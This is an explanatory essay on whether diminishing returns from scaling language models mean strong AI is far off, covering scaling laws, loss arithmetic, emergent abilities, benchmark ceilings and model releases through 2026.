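# Diminishing returns from scaling language models, and whether they mean strong AI is far off

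## How language models are scaled, and the argument that strong AI is far off

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. By choosing one token after another, the model can produce an essay, a computer program or a mathematical proof. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Since about 2020, developers have improved these systems largely by scaling them, which means training larger networks on more text with more computing power.

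Some researchers think each increase in computing power now improves language models less than it used to. They conclude that language models will remain weak AI (AI that does some kinds of task well but lacks general ability), and that strong AI, which would match people across nearly all cognitive work, will have to wait for a method that nobody has yet. Other researchers reject some or all of this argument.

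### Parameters, data and compute

A neural network is a very long calculation, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, puts the number of parameters in current models in the hundreds of billions. Training starts with arbitrary parameter values. The network reads text and predicts each next token, and a training algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly to make the real next token more probable. This text, called the training data, includes much of the public web, digitised books and a great deal of code. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

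Developers track how well training is going with a number called the loss, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, shows how to calculate it from the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

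loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, and at 0.05 it adds 3.0. A lower loss is better, and seemingly small differences matter a good deal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, measured on text that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and its successor GPT-4 about 0.91. This means the typical probability on the correct token rose only from about 37 per cent to about 40 per cent, yet GPT-4 could usefully work through a problem in written steps, an ability that later reasoning models built on. Raschka cautions that the loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds that it still tracks perceived real-world performance surprisingly well.

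The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces developers' heavy spending on size to a 2020 result by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI. They found that the loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve as parameters, data and compute grow, and that details such as the width and depth of the network hardly affect it. Researchers call such a fitted curve a scaling law. Because the curve holds over many orders of magnitude, a developer can train a few small models and forecast how a huge one will perform before paying for it. Such forecasts are useful because a large training run usually costs tens of millions of dollars and can take months, according to another textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

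Kaplan's group advised putting most of any extra compute into more parameters. A second team later repeated the analysis with larger models and a more careful set-up, and concluded instead that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, so a model with twice the parameters should train on twice the tokens. By that standard, GPT-3 and other models of its time had trained on far too little text for their size. Some of the progress that followed therefore came from using compute better.

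### Where the compute goes

Most of the early scaling debate concerned pretraining, the stage in which the network learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats this stage as the source of a model's intelligence and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, so this view also indicates where a leading developer thinks its spending matters.

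Developers then use compute for reinforcement learning (RL). They give the model tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts at each, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) distinguishes the compute used to generate the attempts, judge them, and update the parameters. Having a second model score each intermediate step gives the algorithm more guidance than checking only the final answer, but it takes more compute.

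The remaining compute, called test-time compute, is used to answer questions after training has finished. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, produce many replies and take the most common one, or search through a branching tree of partial solutions. Developers pay for training once, but the cost of answering recurs with every question and multiplies when someone runs hundreds of copies in parallel on one problem.

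The balance among these uses has shifted. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes an expert panel every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports, among the 2026 panel's main findings, that scaling is running into limits of data and compute and that the frontier is therefore moving towards reasoning and test-time compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, gives the panel's reasons: new high-quality text is running short, and compute for the most advanced models costs too much. A developer can run short of text or money even while each additional unit of input would still improve a model as much as before, so the panel's finding differs slightly from the claim that returns are diminishing, although news coverage tends to merge the two.

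*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the loss at the end of pretraining predicts how well a model performs after reinforcement learning (RL), and concluded that diminishing gains in pretraining lead to diminishing gains after RL. If that holds for the largest models, moving compute from pretraining to RL does not entirely avoid diminishing returns.

### Benchmarks

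A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers, and researchers compare models by the share each gets right. Scores cannot pass 100 per cent, so as models keep improving, the best ones all end up near the top and researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart.

A benchmark can reach its ceiling quickly. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* cites SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, on which the best performance rose from 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in a single year. From then on, a plot of that benchmark alone would show progress stopping.

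### The argument in steps

The case for strong AI being far off, set out so that each part can stand or fall by itself, goes like this:

1. Scaling language models brings diminishing returns.
2. Scaled language models will therefore stay weak AI, and strong AI needs a different method.
3. A different method is far off.

So strong AI is far off.

A "different method" here means a change as large as the arrival of deep learning or the transformer, so a better way of doing RL would not count. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, displaced hand-written rules. The transformer is the 2017 network design that today's language models are built on.

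Step 1 has the firmest support because it follows partly from the scaling laws themselves. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that, on a curve of this shape, each additional unit of parameters, data or compute still improves the loss, but by less than the one before. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) claims the same for ability, based on a curve fitted to models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. The curve climbs steeply, reaches 90 per cent at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95. Near the top, a tenfold increase in compute adds one or two percentage points. But scores on an exam with a maximum have to flatten even if the models keep improving, so this figure combines diminishing returns with the effect of the exam's ceiling. The paper also treats 90 per cent as a presumed threshold for strong AI, which is a lot to infer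 from a multiple-choice exam.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1. Suppose the first tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on some open-ended scale of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total never reaches 20. If the later increases instead add 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any level, though perhaps at a price nobody can pay. Returns diminish in both cases, so step 1 is true in both. Step 2 also depends on how quickly the gains shrink and how far away strong AI is on the ability scale, and the shape of the loss curve does not determine either.

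A similar, older argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many problems the work grows so steeply that a slightly larger case becomes infeasible, and critics of AI risk have concluded that AI will never be much better than people at real-world tasks. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* counters that these critics leave out the extra resources an AI could acquire, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate advantage in results. In that exchange, "weak" AI means AI that is not much stronger than a human, rather than AI that lacks general ability.

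Step 3 has less argument behind it than the other two, and the evidence for it is mixed. Transformer describes several rivals to the language model. The best known are world models, which learn from video and other observation to predict what an action will cause. The article notes that their use in planning is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded AMI Labs to pursue them. Other alternatives are still largely theoretical. However, the search for alternatives now has substantial funding. Transformer also raises the possibility that language models will reach general ability before any alternative matures, which would make step 3 irrelevant.

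### Two meanings of "weak AI progress"

People who call AI progress weak may mean that it is slow, or that it is progress in the wrong kind of AI. These arguments have different premises, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

The slow-progress argument depends on step 1. It also requires that nothing makes up the difference, because a developer who gets less from each tenfold increase in compute can still advance quickly by buying compute faster or finding more efficient methods. The futurist Naam offers a careful version of the argument in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, which disputes the forecast that AI systems will improve themselves at explosive speed. He sees diminishing returns at every step of that process, and finds that running more agents (models that act on their own over many steps) in parallel solves problems sooner but does much less to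 make harder problems solvable. This is a stronger reason to doubt explosive self-improvement than to think strong AI is far off. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the piece on his blog, is unsure how much it matters while the underlying models keep improving at such a steady and impressive rate.

The wrong-kind argument does not depend on step 1. Transformer quotes LeCun's version: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). That could be true even if every tenfold increase in compute brought the same improvement as the last. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize for progress towards general intelligence, made the same argument in a 2024 podcast interview. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reports his view that language models can still become more powerful, autonomous and useful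 but are a dead end on the way to strong AI. Chollet also gave a reason for step 3, as he thought the rush of funding into language models had starved other approaches and set the field back by five to ten years.

On this view, language models lack the ability to learn new work from a little experience. Transformer gives the example of driving. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence. The software in Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles, with billions more in simulation, and still makes odd mistakes. A language model has been trained on driving manuals but cannot drive, and its parameters stay fixed once training ends. If strong AI requires learning from so little experience, a model could score higher every year without getting any closer to strong AI.

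Rapid yearly gains are strong evidence against the claim that progress is slow, but someone who thinks language models are the wrong kind of system can accept all of those gains. That person should change their mind if a scaled-up language model learns an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The models of 2023 are a poor guide to any of this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that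 the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That is a rate per year, and Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute, which would bear more directly on step 1. Progress on everyday work looks less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and finds that, between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than predicted. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not reach far beyond mathematics and code, in which case the same models might still plan a wedding badly.

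## What "diminishing returns" means

Step 1 of the argument, that scaling language models brings diminishing returns, can mean at least three different things:

1. Each tenfold increase in compute improves models by less than the one before (shrinking returns to compute).
2. A new model does worse than the scaling law fitted to smaller models predicted (a below-trend result).
3. Models gain less ability each year than they used to (a slowing pace of progress).

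Returns to compute in language models have diminished for as long as anyone has measured them. Diminishing returns don't imply that results have fallen below the trend or that progress is slowing, either of which would be a new development.

The three meanings got mixed together in November 2024, when several news outlets reported, from sources inside the big AI companies, that scaling had begun to bring diminishing returns. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, called the reports technically accurate but easy to misread. In Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, the economist Scott Sumner quoted Bloomberg's account of Orion, an OpenAI model that had finished its first round of training and fallen short of the company's hopes. Sumner already expected something like this. He doubted that reading a hundred more economics textbooks would even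 double the knowledge of someone who had absorbed ten well-chosen ones.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that this was true and should have surprised nobody in the field. "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish," he wrote. Developers had measured how fast the returns shrink and were designing models around those measurements. A model would be news only if it did worse than the measurements implied, and the rumours were too vague to show whether Orion had. Its training might have had a technical fault. It might have predicted text as well as planned without scoring better on tests, or scored better without users noticing. Or it might have had too little compute. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, so a model with only ten times GPT-4's compute could look disappointing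 and still be on trend.

In the note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern proposes reserving the phrase for results that fall below the trend. That would avoid some confusion, but most people use it in the ordinary economic sense.

### The two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to about 1.5 billion parameters on web text. They fitted one curve for each input, on the assumption that the other inputs are plentiful:

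L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data and C the training compute. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on how the developer splits text into tokens, and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as each input grows. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Kaplan's group saw no deviation from the curves at the largest values they tested, but noted that the curves have to flatten somewhere before the loss reaches zero.

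Given the exponent for compute, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. If a model starts with a loss of 4, the first tenfold increase reduces it by 0.43, while the sixth reduces it by only 0.24, to 2.0. Halving the loss therefore takes six tenfold increases, or about a million times the compute.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

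L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor, an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, since even a perfect model cannot predict every next word. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too few training tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and if a developer divides it between parameters and tokens in the best way, the sum of these two terms falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor, and halving that part takes about 90 times the compute.

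Thirty per cent sounds much better than Kaplan's 11, but it is 30 per cent of a much smaller quantity. Hoffmann's group, at DeepMind, trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 1.86, and ten times more to about 1.81. Halving the total is impossible at any price, because the floor is in the way. (The floor applies only to one mixture of text, cut into tokens in one way, so there is no contradiction in GPT-4 having a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test text.)

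The exact numbers are less reliable than the general shape. In this fit, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.46, and Hoffmann's group reported a confidence interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for that exponent. Their two other methods gave 0.49 and 0.50. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed their data, disputes the confidence intervals.

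Returns to compute shrink along any one curve, but researchers can also find a better curve. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the training tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0. Kaplan's team had advised researchers with ten times the compute to use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann's group traced that advice partly to the team's use of the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to.

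OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model whose returns from added compute diminished about as much as expected. Shortly after training began, the company forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. It used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, a power law with a floor, and the forecast was very accurate. Each tenfold increase in compute on the way to GPT-4 had reduced the loss by less than the one before, and OpenAI had predicted roughly how much less.

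### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord uses this arithmetic to argue that AI scaling is both shockingly impressive and shockingly unimpressive. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. On Kaplan's exponents, the compute needed then grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Problems that computer scientists consider tractable rarely involve powers above 3.

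Ord argues that Kaplan's graphs make this look less steep than it is, because both axes are logarithmic and the software scaled them so that the line runs from corner to corner. The compute axis covers many powers of ten, while the loss axis covers about half of one. He also thinks Hoffmann's results make the picture worse, because at high compute the loss falls more slowly than a plain power law predicts. A floor below which the loss cannot fall would produce that bend in the line.

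The impressive side of the paradox is how fast compute grew and models improved with it. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. Each step used roughly 70 times more compute and brought an obvious improvement. Ord thinks people like Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who helped start the scaling era at OpenAI, were enthusiastic because they saw that a large company could afford thousands of times more compute than anyone had used, and that the result might be worth far more than it cost. But the room for such growth is finite. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that developers have already increased compute a millionfold to halve the error. Halving it again would take another millionfold increase, and he thinks a third halving is probably out of the question.

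Ord argues that progress has been impressive over time but not per unit of compute. He cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these made effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. At that rate, Kaplan's formula gives a fall in loss of about 12 per cent a year for as long as the growth lasts, although each extra unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the last. On Ord's account, better algorithms do not change the exponent, but only reduce the compute needed to reach any given loss.

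The pace would drop if, for instance, developers stopped increasing their budgets. It has not dropped so far on this measure. Cotra and Denain found in 2026 that the pace had increased, which is compatible with shrinking returns to compute.

Ord's arithmetic is correct, but his most striking number depends on how the loss is measured. Halving the loss takes a million times more compute on Kaplan's curve. On Hoffmann's, no amount of compute is enough once a model is close to the floor, but halving only the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times more. Lower loss matters only for what it lets a model do, and Ord accepts that real-world effects may scale much better than the standard measures do. He also suggests that poor scaling is a sign that better methods exist, since the human mind reaches general intelligence without reading an internet's worth of text. This is the closest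 he comes to step 2, and he offers it as a possibility.

He has continued to distinguish the three claims since then. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of his essays, he says he is neutral on whether the scaling laws for pretraining will continue to hold, so he is not predicting below-trend results. But he thinks adding compute is becoming a less practical way to improve models, even if the laws hold. He expected the pace to slow perhaps a little in 2026 and appreciably from 2027.

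### From loss to ability

All of these formulas describe loss, and a small fall in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. Loss fell by about 8 per cent between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored among the bottom 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 among the top 10 per cent. How big a gain looks depends heavily on the scale, though. In points, the score rose from 213 to 298 out of 400, which is large but much less dramatic.

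The effect is strongest for tasks that a model has to get entirely right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives a simple mathematical model of it. Suppose an answer is n tokens long and the language model gets each one right with probability p. If mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^n. For an answer of 50 tokens, a model with p = 0.95 (a loss of about 0.05 per token) succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, and one with p = 0.99 (a loss of about 0.01) succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer's group acknowledge, and a model that can check its work may recover from some of them. But the pattern matches many published results.

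Those results had started an argument about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer's group attributed the apparent jumps in ability to the scoring. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When the group rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved steadily with model size. With enough extra test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

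Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied by testing more than 30 models they had trained. On eight of their twelve tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and school mathematics problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For the two multiple-choice exams among the four, they also tried metrics that give partial credit. They still found the threshold, although one of these metrics had been improving before it.

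Even if Schaeffer's group are right about most cases, a model that gets most of the digits right is no use to someone who needs a correct sum. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer metric shows it growing smoothly. For diminishing returns, the label matters less than the fact that usefulness can jump while loss falls slowly. A smaller fall in loss may bring a bigger gain in ability than the last one did if many valuable tasks have thresholds just beyond what current models can do, but hardly any gain if few do.

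The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed to this gap in a 2024 post on their blog, AI Snake Oil. They argued that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, but that no comparable law covers the abilities users care about. They therefore saw no guarantee that new abilities would keep arriving and "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to strong AI. But their point also works against step 1, because if nobody can predict abilities from the loss, then shrinking gains in loss do not show that gains in ability are shrinking.

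Researchers can predict some abilities. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded forecasts of its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that such forecasts are useful when the largest of the small models has at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. If all the small models fall below that, the errors grow and the fitted numbers become unreliable. A developer can therefore forecast results on a particular test perhaps one generation ahead, which is much too short a range to establish that scaled language models will stay weak AI.

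### Tests with a ceiling

The ceiling on a benchmark score can disguise steady improvement. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of a model's remaining mistakes, for ever:

| Compute | Wrong answers | Score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40.0% | 60.0% | |
| 10× | 28.0% | 72.0% | 12.0 |
| 100× | 19.6% | 80.4% | 8.4 |
| 1,000× | 13.7% | 86.3% | 5.9 |
| 10,000× | 9.6% | 90.4% | 4.1 |

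The model improves by the same proportion each time, but the points gained fall by two thirds. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the method was reaching its limit.

The main problem with *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Hemant Shukla's paper on MMLU-Pro scores, is that the gain of one or two points he reports applies only at the high-compute end of his curve. He puts the gain per tenfold increase in compute at about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

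He built the curve from an S-shaped function, which levels off by design, and anchored it to the results of two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. He tried several other functions and took their agreement at high compute as a sign that the result was robust, but any functions that level off just under 100 will agree there. His exponent for compute, 0.34, comes from Hoffmann's formula, where it applies to the number of parameters. The formula gives 0.15 for compute.

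Shukla's threshold for strong AI, 90 per cent on the exam, creates a bigger problem, because his curve reaches it at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Ord estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used twice that, and he describes GPT-4.5, released in 2025, as a tenfold step up in compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* judges that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 20,000 times the compute at Shukla's threshold, will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. If 90 per cent on this exam did mark strong AI, his own curve would show that scaling had already produced it, and his conclusion that scale alone is no longer the path to it would be wrong. If it does not, a plateau in exam scores is weak evidence about how far away strong AI is.

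*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extrapolated OpenAI's HumanEval curve and converted compute into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. It projected that a $10 million model would solve about 64 per cent of the problems, a $100 million model 74 per cent, a $1 billion model about 80 per cent, and a $1 trillion model just over 91 per cent. As in the table, each tenfold increase in spending removes roughly a quarter of the remaining failures. The curve covered only the third-easiest group of problems, and GPT-4 scored 67 per cent on the whole test.

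The projection was already out of date as a forecast of what models would be able to do when it was published. The record on HumanEval was 94.4 per cent, above the score projected for a trillion dollars, because programmers had found better ways of using GPT-4. Lohn acknowledged this and concluded that ingenuity can do more than money. It is almost impossible to check the projection as an estimate of the effect of compute alone, since no developer has spent a billion dollars repeating GPT-4's recipe with nothing else changed.

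Lohn went wrong when he turned from diminishing returns to the pace of scaling. He saw early signs that diminishing returns were making developers less interested in larger models, and noted that the gaps between GPT releases had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Three years later, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That money pays for much more than individual training runs, but it is hard to reconcile with developers losing interest in larger models.

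## Returns to larger models

Developers have kept paying for larger models, but their spending does not show how much better those models are. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute in 2023, and the other leading American developers now do much the same. Test scores and prices are public, but compute figures are mostly estimates. Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

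Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of models, explains how to estimate training compute when developers do not report it. An outsider can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the fraction of that speed the developer probably achieved. Someone who knows the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) can instead calculate 6 × N × D. When several of these inputs are guesses, the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

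### The reports of November 2024

The Information, a technology news site, reported on 9 November 2024 that OpenAI's Orion had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees did not find it reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Google's new Gemini was falling short of the company's hopes, and that Anthropic's planned Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found a rival company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on social media that there was no wall.

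The reports of disappointment were probably accurate, but they were too vague to show that results fell below the trend, as Gwern objected in the case of Orion. The account of Claude 3.5 Opus came closest to showing this, because it compared the model's performance with what was expected from a model of its size. Anthropic never released that model, and nobody outside the company knows how it set its expectations or whether a fault in training explains the shortfall.

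Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, according to Epoch AI, its index of AI capabilities began rising faster in early 2024, when people were already saying that pretraining had run out of room. Progress can speed up even when the results of pretraining are disappointing, if the gains come from elsewhere, such as longer reasoning.

Many of the models released around then were not especially large, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was one of the best coding models of its day. According to a note reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic did not consider it a 10²⁶ FLOP model, had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training it, and expected future models to be much bigger. GPT-4, released two years earlier, had cost perhaps $100 million. The releases of that period are therefore weak evidence about the returns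 to size, because they mostly reflect better methods applied to models of moderate size.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and called it the company's largest model so far. Ord estimates that it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which makes it the kind of model Gwern had described, one that could disappoint people and still be on trend.

OpenAI published GPT-4.5's scores next to those of GPT-4o, its cheaper general model, and o3-mini, a small model that RL had taught to reason at length before answering:

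| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on both tests, and its gain in factual knowledge was large. The two models differed in more than size, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from compute. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because a much smaller model that reasoned before answering got more than twice as many of the mathematics problems right. OpenAI also charged developers 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 to read a given amount of text as for GPT-4o. Few customers wanted to pay that much when there was a cheaper way to improve the scores they cared about, and OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service that July.

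GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Its name suggested another step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and sceptics took its lukewarm reception as evidence against scaling. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it had focused on RL on a smaller base model. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. OpenAI has not published a figure, so Epoch AI inferred its estimate from what outsiders know about the company's chips and schedule. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 was not a larger model, so it did not test whether larger models are better.

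### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest jump came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The company decided against a general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities" and instead offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Anthropic measured the jump with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Todd explains combines 37 benchmarks into one number. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic's models had previously taken roughly six months to gain that much. Anthropic then fitted one straight line to its models' scores up to a chosen break and another to the scores after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of improvement rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and with the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Moving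 the break by one model changes the estimated speed-up from 1.9 times to 4.3 times, so the estimate depends far too much on one data point to establish a new trend.

Much of the jump may have come from unusually high training compute. Anthropic has not published a compute figure, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP based on the company's chip supply. That would be 50 times Ord's estimate for GPT-4 and roughly in line with Epoch AI's long-run trend for the largest training runs, extended to 2026. A run that was ordinary for the industry could still have been a big step for Anthropic if its earlier models were below that trend.

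The price also suggests a larger model. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the rate for Opus 4.6. Larger models usually have higher prices, but a company with the best model on the market and too few chips can also charge more than its costs require. Leaked material had described a new tier of models above Opus, which is also consistent with a larger model, though a leak is weaker evidence than a price.

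Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. If size explained much of Mythos Preview's jump, one would expect a cheaper model from nearly the same date not to share it. However, the newest methods may not have been ready in time for Opus 4.7. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret. That explanation is compatible with a larger training run, since the research may have made a run of that size worthwhile.

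If size did cause the jump, that is evidence against the view that larger models have stopped being better. The jump would also be hard to repeat, because a developer that moves ahead of its compute trend in one run has to return to the trend in later runs.

By the autumn, the scores looked as if they were rising at a sustained faster pace, rather than returning to the old pace after a single jump. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks investigating AI research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the research.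 The blogger Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone are still consistent with Mythos having been a one-off step. The unreleased models that METR also saw rule this out.

METR's finding concerns only the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Compute could have kept growing at its old rate and contributing as much each year as before, while AI assistance supplied the extra progress. Mythos Preview's size could therefore explain a good deal of its ability, even if the faster pace since then has another cause.

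### Small models that overtake large ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known sceptical case in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in April 2024. It outscored Falcon 180B, a leading open model from the previous year with about 22 times as many parameters. Newer, smaller models have also outscored older, larger ones in other model families, and Hooker concludes that larger models are no longer reliably better.

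Llama 3 8B has about a twenty-second of Falcon 180B's parameters, but the difference in training compute is smaller, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × N × D rule, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10²⁴. Llama 3 8B therefore did better with about a fifth of the compute, which is still impressive.

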